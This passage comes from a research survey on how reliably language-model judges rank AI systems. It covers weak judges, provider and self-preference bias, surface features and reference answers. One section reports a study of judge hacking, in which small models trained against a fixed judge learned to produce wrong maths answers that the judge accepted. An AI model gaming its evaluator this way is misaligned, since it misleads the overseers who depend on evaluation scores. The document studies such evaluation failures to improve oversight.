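| Maths | Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.64 | 1 of 8 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The judge predicted well in cybersecurity, where every new model was stronger than it was, but did worse than the baseline in maths, where it was about as able as the best new models. Some of the differences in ability are within the margin of error, particularly in cybersecurity, where the margin is about 0.4 either way, but the judge still did not do worst where it was weakest. Coding and cybersecurity solutions record each step a model took with its tools, which may reveal more about its ability than a correct maths answer does.

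This is the best evidence that a weaker language model can assess stronger ones, but the judges could solve every problem on which they compared solutions. The study therefore doesn't test whether they can judge solutions to problems they can't solve, as weaker judges often must. It also measures errors in predicted ability, not in ranking. In coding, an error of 0.11 corresponds to about 0.3 units, which is small enough to separate the strongest new model (1.91) from the weakest (0.86) but not from the second strongest (1.70).

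The study reports that the choice of judge makes little difference. Switching between the three candidate judges changed the squared error for a subject and period by a median of 0.30, compared with a median gap of 1.09 between pairwise judging and the baseline. The 0.30 change is small relative to that gap but larger than the method's average error of 0.26. All the candidates were among the three strongest models of their half-year, so the study doesn't show how a weak judge would perform.

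When the study used models from 2023 as judges to predict the scientific ability of models from early 2026, the error rose from 0.25 to 10.39. In another test, the error was 0.14 for models one half-year from the judge's generation and 0.59 for those two half-years away, with no detectable difference between older and newer models. Unfamiliar solutions or poor calibration would explain that pattern better than weakness, since a newer judge should not be too weak to assess older models.

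The failure on the first reasoning models is also inconclusive, because they were both a new kind of model and much further ahead of the judge than the conventional models were, and either difference could have caused the errors. The maths judge for early 2025, Llama 3.3 70B, had an ability of −1.21, and all eight new models were stronger. The three conventional models were at most 0.7 units above it, while the five reasoning models, which it underrated, were 1.3 to 2.0 units above it.

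### Ranking customer-service agents

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tests judges on a task whose outcome a program can check. The 25 agents are language models from six providers, most of them run at both a lower temperature and 0.7, which makes the output more varied. The agents handled up to 164 retail and airline requests from the τ²-bench benchmark, with another language model playing the customer. An agent's *reward* is the share of requests it completed, which the benchmark determines mainly by checking the final state of a database. Four judges read each conversation, including the agent's tool calls, and scored it from 1 to 7 for how well the agent followed company policy and solved the customer's problem.

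The ranking by Claude Opus 4.8 had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by reward, and correlations for the four judges ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. The result was almost the same, 0.93, when a model from a different provider played the customer.

The judges were much less reliable on single conversations. The agent had failed the task in 20% of the conversations that Opus 4.8 scored highly, compared with 40% of all conversations. As in the quiz experiment, averaging the scores produced a good ranking even though the judges were only modestly accurate on single items.

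The good ranking also depended on what the judges assessed. A panel of three people rated 150 conversations for customer satisfaction without knowing whether the task had succeeded. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the failure rate of the whole sample (57.3%). Satisfaction ratings from a language model that did not see the tool calls were little better at predicting task success. An evaluator's ratings can agree well with people's and still not indicate task success if the people rate something else.

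The judges ranked two agents in the wrong order much more often when the agents' rewards were close. Bodhwani and colleagues call a pair near-equal if the rewards differ by less than 0.1. Opus 4.8 gave the worse agent the higher score in 27 of 87 near-equal pairs (31%), but in only 2 of the 211 other pairs (0.9%). When the rewards differed by less than 0.05, it was wrong 45% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

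The correlation of 0.94 comes largely from the spread in the agents' rewards, which run from 0.28 to 0.87. Among the 11 best agents, the four judges' correlations were between 0.25 and 0.51, and none was statistically significant. A developer choosing between leading agents would learn much less from these judges than the overall correlation implies.

### Why did the judges fail at the top?

Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the failure to the agents being nearly equal, not to the judges being too weak. They argue that if weakness were the cause, the most capable judges should have avoided the failure. They also ran three of the judges as agents on the same tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 84% of them, Opus 4.8 82% and GPT-5.4 77%, while the best agent completed 87%. GPT-5.4 was the weakest of the three, yet its overall ranking tied for the most accurate.

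These figures show that a judge doesn't need to be the best agent to produce a good overall ranking. Six of the ranked agents had a higher reward than GPT-5.4, though the largest difference was only 10 points. But all three judges performed at about the level of the best agents, with none clearly weaker or stronger, so comparing them gives little evidence about whether a judge's weakness affects its rankings.

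Their appendix gives the reward and two judges' rankings for each agent. The table shows the top 11 by reward, with ranks out of all 25.

| Agent | Reward | Rank by reward | Rank by Opus 4.8 | Rank by GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, temperature 0.7 | 0.87 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.81 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, temperature 0.7 | 0.80 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
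| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.78 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, temperature 0.7 | 0.75 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, temperature 0.7 | 0.74 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Haiku 4.5, temperature 0.7 | 0.66 | 11 | 10 | 13 |

The 11 agents' rewards span 0.21, more than twice the limit for a near-equal pair, and at least 14 of the 55 pairs differ by more than that limit.

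Both judges put the three OpenAI agents in the top three places, although two of them rank only seventh and ninth by reward. The appendix describes this as a preference for a style, and it accounts for most of Opus 4.8's errors at the top. The correlation between Opus 4.8's ranking and the reward is 0.48 among all 11 agents, but 0.81 among the eight that aren't from OpenAI. Those eight span the same range of rewards as all 11, so the low correlation among all 11 can't be due only to the agents having similar rewards.

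When GPT-5.5 is the judge, leaving out the OpenAI agents raises the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.38, because GPT-5.5 also ranks both DeepSeek agents above every Claude agent. It even ranks Qwen3-235B, with a reward of 0.59, above Opus 4.6, with a reward of 0.87. It orders 16 of the 211 wide pairs wrongly, and those errors can't be explained by the agents being nearly equal.

Yet both judges correctly order models from the same provider. They put Opus above Sonnet, Sonnet above Haiku, and GPT-5.5 above GPT-5.4, even though the closest Opus and Sonnet agents are only 0.03 apart. These are only a few models and the correct order could be luck, but it suggests the judges can detect small differences in quality when the agents have a similar style. Most of their errors at the top of the ranking are between agents from different providers.

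Opus 4.8 still has trouble ordering agents that are close in quality. It also misorders about a quarter of the near-equal pairs among the 14 weaker agents, which are well below its own level. Among the top 11, it misorders about 40% of near-equal pairs, but under 30% when the three OpenAI agents are left out. If Opus 4.8 were too weak to judge the best agents, it should make many more errors among the top 11 than among the weaker 14 even without those three, and there is little sign of that.

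But a small gap between agents can't cause ranking errors by itself in this experiment, because the judge and the program that checks the outcome assess the same conversations. A judge that always recognised success would reproduce the reward ranking exactly, even for agents that differed by a single task. A small gap only makes the ranking more sensitive to the judge's existing errors. The judge can make these errors at random, because it prefers certain agents, or because it can't follow what the agent did.

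Averaging all four judges left the error rate on near-equal pairs at 31%, although averaging should reduce errors that are random and independent between judges. Bodhwani and colleagues say the judges get the same pairs wrong, which suggests a shared preference or blind spot. Elsewhere in the appendix, they stress that the errors differ between evaluators, since all five got only 4 of the 60 misordered pairs wrong. But that comparison includes the evaluator that rated only satisfaction, which may explain part of the difference.

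The sample is also too small for firm conclusions. The measured error rate is 31%, but the true rate for comparable agents could plausibly be anywhere from 11.6% to 50% (95% confidence interval). The interval is this wide because the 87 pairs reuse the same few models. The error rate is still clearly higher than the rate for wide pairs, which supports the claim that small gaps are harder to judge but doesn't explain why.

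The correlations among the top 11 are just as uncertain. With 11 independent agents, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so a judge with a correlation of 0.51 may be fairly good or nearly useless. The uncertainty is even greater because the 11 agents come from only six models.

### A test that could separate closeness from weakness

A better experiment would vary the gap between agents and the strength of the judge separately. To create a known gap, researchers could run a strong agent several times on each task and assemble two sets of its conversations, one with 85% successes and the other with 80%. Both sets would have the same style, so a judge's preference for one provider could not affect the result. Dorner and colleagues did something similar by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's answers to create slightly better versions of the model.

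The researchers would do the same with a weak agent, for example with 45% and 40% successes, and give all four sets to judges ranging from much weaker than the strong agent to clearly stronger. The explanations predict different results:

- If the problem is closeness, even strong judges will make errors when they see few conversations. The errors will be about as common for the weak agent as for the strong one, and they will become rarer as the number of conversations grows.
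- If the problem is weakness, weak judges will order the weak agent's sets correctly but not the strong agent's, and stronger judges will order both correctly. More conversations will help a weak judge little if it can hardly tell the strong agent's successes from its failures.

Zhou and colleagues found that wrong answers from stronger models are harder to spot, which makes the second result plausible. Their judges sometimes assessed answers to problems they could not solve, whereas the judges in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* never did. The experiment should therefore report results separately for tasks the judge can and can't complete.

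The researchers could also measure bias by comparing sets of attempts from different providers' agents, with exactly the same success rate on the same tasks. An unbiased judge would give each set about the same average score. If a judge consistently scored one provider's set higher, it would be responding to something other than success.

Confirming the results on real agents would take more tasks than GAUGE used. If two agents each complete about 80% of their tasks and their results are independent, a 5-point gap between them would be twice its standard error only with about 500 tasks per agent. Researchers could first test a weak judge without collecting new conversations, by having Llama 3.1 8B, which completed only about a third of the GAUGE tasks, judge the existing conversations of the 11 best agents.

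## Which systems does an evaluator wrongly favour?

Evaluators can be biased towards some systems, as Claude Opus 4.8 was towards OpenAI's agents in the GAUGE experiment. Researchers have linked such biases to copied text, similarity between the system and the evaluator, differences between machine and human writing, and developers optimising systems for the evaluator's scores.

### Surface features that stand in for quality

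A summary is *faithful* if the article supports everything in it. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) examines two learned metrics of faithfulness, FactCC and DAE. Both compare the summary with the article, without a reference summary. FactCC was trained on article sentences that a program had altered, and DAE on human labels for words and the grammatical links between them.

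Durmus and colleagues compared these metrics with *density*, the average length of the passages that a summary copies word for word from the article. A summary made of copied sentences is less likely to contain anything false, but two summaries can copy equally much when only one of them is faithful. On single summaries, both metrics correlated more strongly with density than with human ratings of faithfulness (0.76 versus 0.38 for DAE, and 0.59 versus 0.36 for FactCC).

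The next table shows the percentage of system pairs that each evaluator ordered as people did. The first column of results covers 16 news summarisers. The second covers only those that mostly wrote their own sentences (*abstractive* systems) and had an average faithfulness rating above 4.5 out of 5, a group that included the best systems of the time.

| Evaluator | All pairs | Abstractive, faithful systems |
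| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage (share of the summary's words found in the article) | 56.5 | 26.6 |
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |
| FactCC, rebuilt on a newer network | 77.9 | 27.7 |
| The same network, trained not to use density | 85.3 | 59.2 |

Neither learned metric ordered the 16 systems better than density did. Both metrics ranked most pairs of abstractive, faithful systems in the wrong order. These systems were close in quality, which could explain an accuracy near 50%, but not one well below it. The metrics probably favoured systems that copied a little more, even when those systems were less faithful. However, the percentages come from few pairs, because the group contains only some of the 16 systems.

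To reduce the reliance on copying, Durmus and colleagues trained a metric that predicts both faithfulness and density from the same internal vector. Training reverses the error signal from the density output before it reaches the shared part of the network, so the network learns vectors that help predict faithfulness but make density hard to predict. The correlation with density fell to 0.28, and accuracy on the abstractive, faithful systems rose from 27.7% to 59.2%. The two networks compared differ only in the density output, so the improvement is good evidence that copying had caused many of the errors. But 59.2% is not much better than guessing, and the method only works for a feature that developers have identified and can measure.

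Metrics for chatbots have a similar weakness. On one of three collections of conversations, a simple combination of a reply's length and how predictable its wording was agreed with human ratings better than any learned metric, even though it ignores what the other speaker said. Durmus and colleagues tested this only on single replies, so their results don't show that whole chatbots are ranked in the wrong order.

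Surface features can mislead people too. *Bidimensional Leaderboards* (Kasai, Sakaguchi et al., 2022) sampled 25 news summaries that crowdworkers had rated much higher than experts had. One author reassessed them and judged all 25 to be bad. In one case, the article said that Arsenal's manager did not know exactly why a footballer had chosen the club, but the fluent summary said he did not know whether the player had decided to join. A metric trained on such crowd ratings could learn to favour fluent systems over accurate ones.

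### When a judge grades its own outputs

A language model that judges a ranking it also competes in may favour its own output. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people, without being told who had written them. It saw every pair in both orders.

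The study did not collect human ratings, but comparing the judges' preferences can still reveal bias. Suppose GPT-4's summaries are better than GPT-3.5's 60% of the time. An unbiased GPT-4 would prefer its own summaries 60% of the time and an unbiased GPT-3.5 would prefer its own 40% of the time, for a total of 100%. For every pair of models, the total was more than 100%. At least one judge in each pair must therefore have preferred its own summaries too often, though the total doesn't show which one.

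Models may favour their own writing partly because they can recognise it. GPT-4 told its summaries apart from others with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, the models' preference for those summaries grew roughly in proportion. In another test, the prompt named the author of each summary but swapped the names. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labelled with their own name on one of the two news collections, but there was no clear effect on the other. Panickssery and colleagues do not claim to have proved that recognition causes the preference.

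If it does, a weak judge might be less biased towards itself when it grades stronger systems. Without extra training, Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. But Llama 2 is a poor test of this idea, because it reversed its preference in 89% of cases when the two summaries swapped places.

A judge may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. To separate the two cases, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, general-knowledge questions and programming tasks, where a program can check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. On questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly, the study measured:

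- the *legitimate share*, which is how often the judge's answer was the right one when the judge preferred it;
- the *harmful rate*, which is how often the judge preferred its own answer when that answer was wrong.

On maths, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. When it preferred its own answer, that answer was nearly always right, but it also usually preferred its own answer when that answer was wrong. Both figures can be high because the judge was usually the better solver. For example, if its answer is right on 95 of 100 such questions, it might prefer that answer all 95 times and prefer its own wrong answer on four of the other five. It would then have chosen itself 99 times and been right 95 times, a legitimate share of 96%.

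Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly prefer themselves for good reason. That holds against the seven opponents in the study, several of which were small, but it would not hold against a stronger system. Suppose the rival is right on 70 of the 100 questions and the judge on the other 30. If the judge always prefers its own right answers, a harmful rate of 86% gives it another 60 wins, for a total of 90 when it deserves 30. Weaker judges tended to have lower harmful rates in the study, particularly on maths and general knowledge, so 86% is probably too high for a weak judge, but any rate above 29% would still put the judge's model first.

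Writing out reasoning before the verdict lowered the harmful rate on maths and general knowledge for every model tested. Models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates, but they were also trained differently from the ordinary versions in other ways, so longer reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

Leaderboards can avoid this conflict of interest by leaving the judge out of the ranking. However, a judge can have a high harmful rate without preferring its own writing. If it makes a mistake when answering a question, it may make the same mistake when checking the answer. It would then also favour other systems that give the same wrong answer, even if it were left out of the ranking itself.

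### Systems that make the same mistakes as the judge

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers are after allowing for their accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. The measure, called CAPA, removes this expected agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

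If two models answer four-option questions with 80% and 70% accuracy and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the questions. Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and they pick the same wrong option on a third of those, or 2% of all questions. The expected agreement is therefore 58%. If the models actually agree on 79% of the questions, κ is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they agree perfectly. The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, instead of only its final choice.

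Nine judges graded free-text answers by 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, without a reference answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, above Llama 3.1 70B. It marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama's, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. Some of this is deserved, since a capable judge resembles other capable models more closely. But after controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and score. The correlation was 0.60 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.42 for the 72-billion one, 0.65 for the 8-billion Llama 3.1 judge and 0.45 for the 70-billion one, and 0.65 for both Gemma judges. Weaker judges therefore seem to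 depend more on similarity in two of these three families, which is a direct reason for concern about using them to rank strong systems.

Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but the judges graded free text. This control is imperfect because a model may be better at one format than the other. The cause of the correlation is also uncertain. Models from one family often share a style as well as mistakes, and either could raise the scores they give each other. Shared mistakes are a plausible cause because the judges had no answer key and may have relied on their own solutions, as in the yes-or-no example by Dorner and colleagues. However, judges do not always favour models from their own family. Opus 4.8 ranked the OpenAI agents in GAUGE above all the Claude ones.

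Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This need not change a ranking, because mistakes that every system shares with the judge raise all their scores equally. But a system that avoids a mistake shared by the judge and its rivals is at a disadvantage, because the judge may mark its right answer as wrong. A new model that is better than all the others is the most likely to be penalised this way.

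### Does machine text have an advantage over human text?

Kasai and colleagues tested whether metrics overrate machines compared with people. They used expert ratings of translations, news summaries and image captions, and fitted this model to each metric's scores:

s = β₀m + β₁h + γ + ε

Here s is the metric's score for a text, m is 1 for machine text and 0 for human text, and h is the experts' rating. γ allows for the difficulty of the input, and ε is random error. β₀ is the advantage that a metric gives to machine text over human text that experts rated equally highly. The metrics' scores were put on a common scale, so β₀ is in standard deviations. Metrics that need references used other human texts.

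| Task | Word-matching metric | Neural metric with references | Neural metric without references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese–English translation | BLEU, 0.62 | COMET, 0.27 | COMET-QE, 0.13 |
| English–German translation | BLEU, 0.33 | COMET, 0.08 | COMET-QE, −0.17 |
| News summaries | ROUGE-L, 0.33 | COMET, −0.17 | COMET-QE, 0.02 |
| Image captions | CIDEr, 0.43 | RefCLIP-S, 0.09 | CLIP-S, −0.04 |

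Most metrics overrated machine text, and the word-matching metrics did so most. Kasai and colleagues suggest that people write in more varied ways than machines do. If so, a good human text is more likely to differ from the references and lose points for it. This would also explain why metrics without references favoured machine text less or not at all. The summaries are the weakest evidence because their "human" texts were highlights from news websites, joined automatically. Some contained web addresses or did not read as a coherent whole.

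Later results with language-model judges also suggest that evaluators wrongly favour machine text over human text, but they are not conclusive. All three judges tested by Panickssery and colleagues preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was human. With one exception, they also tended to give human summaries lower scores than machine ones. But some of the human texts came from the same collection of highlights that Kasai and colleagues found noisy, and nobody rated the quality of the summaries, so the judges may have been right to prefer the machine versions.

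A metric that favours all machines over people causes problems mainly when a leaderboard includes human work, because it can then rank a system above people before the system has surpassed them. The bias could also affect a ranking of machines alone if one of them writes more like a person than the others. Kasai and colleagues warn that such metrics discourage developers from building human-like systems, but they did not test whether any system ranked lower for this reason.

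### Optimising a system for its evaluator

Developers can create a bias themselves by using the same metric to improve a system, for example by reranking its outputs, and to measure the improvement. Suppose a system writes ten translations of each sentence and submits the one the metric scores highest. The translations' true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the metric adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of 4, so its scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points.

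If quality and errors follow normal distributions, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 7.7 points. Of this gain, 3²/5² = 36% is real, which is 2.8 points. The remaining 4.9 points come from selecting translations that the metric overrates. If the system's true average was 50 before reranking, it is 52.8 afterwards, but its metric score is 57.7. The metric would therefore wrongly rank it above a rival that does not rerank and has both a true score and a metric score of 55.

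The organisers of WMT therefore warn against trusting automatic rankings of systems tuned for a metric. Evaluating such a system with a different metric removes the bias only if the two metrics' errors are unrelated. Metrics trained on the same ratings may well overrate the same translations, as the three trained metrics in WMT's 2025 automatic ranking apparently did with Shy-hunyuan-MT's.

Training a system on the metric's scores has a similar effect. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained translation systems to score well on BLEURT. The system produced ten candidate translations for each sentence, and training raised the probability of the candidate with the highest BLEURT score relative to the one with the lowest. Crowdworkers then compared the new system's translations with the old one's. The table shows how often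 they judged that the new system conveyed the meaning better or worse, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Translation into English from | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | Better | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 0.167 | 0.195 | 21% | 19% |
| Russian | 0.086 | 0.155 | 26% | 19% |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.202 | 26% | 29% |

BLEURT scores rose in every language, by 80% in Russian. The human evaluation had about 50 comparisons per language, and its results differ by only one to four translations, which is consistent with no improvement. The BLEU score for translations from Japanese fell from 28.8 to 20.8, but that alone does not show that the translations got worse, since BLEU penalises good translations whose wording differs from the reference.

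Shu and colleagues nevertheless consider the improvement meaningful. Across the three languages, crowdworkers found that the new systems preserved more of the source's content in 23% of comparisons and less in 17%. The researchers also inspected 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while their BLEU scores had fallen, and judged 25 better than before and five worse. So training on BLEURT may well have helped a little. But the size of the gain on a metric was a poor guide to how much the translations improved. Systems trained on a version of BLEU gained less than 1 BLEU point, yet crowdworkers found that they conveyed the meaning better than the original systems in 26% of comparisons and worse in 16%.

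### Does a stronger judge resist being fooled?

When a model learns from a judge's verdicts, it may learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, which researchers call *judge hacking*. This could depend on how far the judge's ability exceeds the trained model's, or simply on the judge's accuracy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) varied both to try to separate these explanations. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction.

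Wang trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. The reward for each solution depended on whether a judge model rated it correct. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, had no reference answers and did not change during training. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge.

The judge accepted more answers after training in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded acceptance. Yet average accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and it fell under the weaker judges. One judge of 3 billion parameters accepted 57% of the smaller model's answers before training and 91% after, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. That judge would wrongly rank the trained version above the original. It might also rank the trained version above the untrained larger model, which was right 61% of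 the time but had only 69% of its answers accepted. This comparison is rough, because Wang set thresholds separately for each combination.

The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points when it was rewarded for correct answers instead, so the training method could work with a reliable reward. The smaller model showed no clear gain with either kind of reward.

More accurate judges were fooled less. Wang measured a judge's initial accuracy by how reliably it scored right answers above wrong ones, and found a rank correlation of −0.69 between this accuracy and the eventual extent of hacking. Within each family of judges, the larger one also resisted hacking better. Across families, size predicted resistance poorly, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters differed widely in how well they resisted.

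A large advantage in ability over the trained model did not reliably protect a judge from being fooled. In two comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance, the judge with the larger advantage was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. This counts against the idea that the gap in ability determines how soon a judge is fooled, but Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's accuracy.

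The experiment also provides little evidence about judges that are weaker than the model they train. Only one judge was smaller than its model, and it solved the problems about as well as the model did. Kenton and colleagues (2026), whom Wang cites, trained a model against a weaker judge and found that weakening the judge further made hacking faster. That result fits both explanations, because weakening a judge lowers its accuracy and also puts it further behind the model.

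## What makes a weak evaluator's ranking more reliable?

In Wang's experiment, more accurate judges were harder to fool, but a developer can't always get a more accurate judge. The developer can still improve a weak judge's ranking by giving the judge more information, asking it an easier question, or combining it with other judges.

### Giving the judge the right answer

A judge that has a correct reference can compare an answer with it instead of solving the problem. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much this helps on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, which asked for quantities such as the median performance of a group of devices. A program computed the right answers from a database of 45,441 device records. The six systems that answered the questions were all built on Qwen3-14B, an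 open model with 14 billion parameters. One answered from memory (*closed-book*), four looked up passages in the research literature, and one could also query the database.

Qwen3-14B was also one of the judges, so it graded systems better than itself. Answering from memory, it got only 4.2% of the questions right, while the five systems with access to outside material scored between 13.6% and 52.6%. The table compares Qwen3-14B with Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge.

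| Judge | Shown besides the question and answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Kendall's τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Computed answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Computed answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.33 |
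| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.07 |

Six systems make 15 pairs, so a τ of 0.07 means that Qwen3-14B, judging without help, ordered only 8 pairs correctly. It ranked the closed-book system first, although that system, in effect Qwen3-14B answering unaided, was by far the worst. Of the closed-book answers, 95.8% were wrong, and the judge accepted 67.9% of those, which alone gave the system a score of about 65%.

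With the computed answers, Qwen3-14B ordered 13 pairs correctly, as many as Opus did without them. But a judge that could identify only the best and worst systems would get 9 pairs right. The other four systems scored within 6 points of one another, so six systems are too few to show how well a reference helps a weak judge separate close competitors.

Retrieved passages helped less because the judge saw at most eight of them, while a median can depend on hundreds of records. They raised Qwen3-14B's agreement with the truth from 55.2% to 67.7%, but Opus's only from 84.9% to 86.1%. For the system that queried the database, the judges also saw the queries and their results. Opus then accepted 26.0% of that system's wrong answers, down from 46.6%, since it could detect, for example, a query that computed a mean instead of a median. When given the computed answer, it accepted 0.8%.

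*No Free Labels* (2025) also found that a weaker judge with better references, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, can agree with human annotators more closely than a stronger judge with worse ones. The study recommends human-written references because judges struggle to grade questions they can't answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people looks high. It measured agreement on answers, not rankings, although the two improved together in the solar-cell experiment.

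### Showing the judge the source

An article can have many good summaries, so there is no single right answer to give the judge, but the judge can check a summary against the article. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of an error that a judge can't detect without the source. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its passages did not contain enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

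Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for factual errors in 632 sentences from news summaries, with and without the source article. Without the article, the model flagged 93% of the erroneous sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct ones. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of erroneous sentences it flagged and the share of correct sentences it left alone, rose from 0.565 to 0.769, where 0.5 is chance.

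A more capable judge did not make up for a missing source. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on another collection, which had 1,100 claims. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The comparison covers only three commercial models, and a much weaker judge might not be able to use the source at all.

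Kumar and colleagues did not rank systems, but the formula from Lee and colleagues can help estimate how the improvement could affect a ranking. If a judge's error rates are the same for every system, the gap between two systems' scores is the true gap multiplied by (2 × balanced accuracy − 1). Suppose 90% of one system's sentences are correct and 80% of another's. The judge would measure this 10-point gap as 1.3 points without the article and 5.4 points with it. A small difference in the judge's error rates for the two systems could easily reverse a 1.3-point lead.

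The judge doesn't need the whole source. On answers written from retrieved passages, the three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the source text. With only these sentences, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, though it also raised a few more false alarms. But the text has to be relevant. When Kumar and colleagues showed the judge a source that belonged to a different question, its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The source also helped little with summaries of long documents, where balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700.

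### What a reference costs

The reference must come from a person or program that can avoid the evaluator's mistakes. In the solar-cell experiment, a program could compute every answer from a database. Few tasks allow this, and human experts may write references that are worse than the systems' answers. Lin and colleagues found that the evaluator's own answer is a useful substitute only if the evaluator is already good at the task.

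A correct reference can still mislead a judge when many different outputs are acceptable. On the news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge a human-written reference summary instead of the article did not help, with a balanced accuracy of 0.552. When they gave the judge both, accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618, and the judge flagged 70% of the correct sentences. They suggest that the judge treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported, even when the article supported it.

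For questions with one right answer, by contrast, balanced accuracy was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with the relevant background text and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage is that the evaluator can check for a match, since a right answer to such a question repeats the reference.

In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), language-model judges rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that people considered valid but different from the expected one, compared with about 5% of the plainly correct ones. These rejections could reverse a ranking. Suppose system A answers 80 of 100 riddles correctly, always with the expected answer, and system B answers 84 correctly, 30 of them in an unexpected but valid way. If the judge rejects 5% of the expected answers, 27% of the unexpected but valid ones and every wrong one, A scores 76 (80 × 0.95) and B scores about 73 (54 × 0.95 + 30 ×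 0.73). The judge therefore ranks A above B, even though B answered more riddles correctly.

A list of acceptable answers, like the one in Thakur and colleagues' trivia experiment, reduces this problem. But *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that the judge still inherits any gaps in the list. A system that is better than the people who wrote the list is more likely to give a correct answer they didn't think of.

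### Comparing two answers instead of scoring one

With pairwise comparison, the judge doesn't have to keep to a consistent scale. It worked much better than separate scores when judges assessed models from the following half-year, but those judges were among the best of their time, and results for small judges are mixed.

Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, tested several grading methods with small models. The table shows each method's average Spearman correlation with human ratings when Llama 3 8B ranked different outputs for the same input.

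| Method | News summaries | Dialogue | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score each text | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Average the possible scores, weighted by probability (G-Eval) | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Compare the texts in pairs (PairS) | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Compare each text with five written examples | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Comparing texts in pairs always beat plain scoring here, but G-Eval did better than both on stories. With Mistral 7B as the judge, pairwise comparison led only on dialogue. So a developer with a small judge should test both methods on texts that people have rated, rather than assume pairwise comparison is better.

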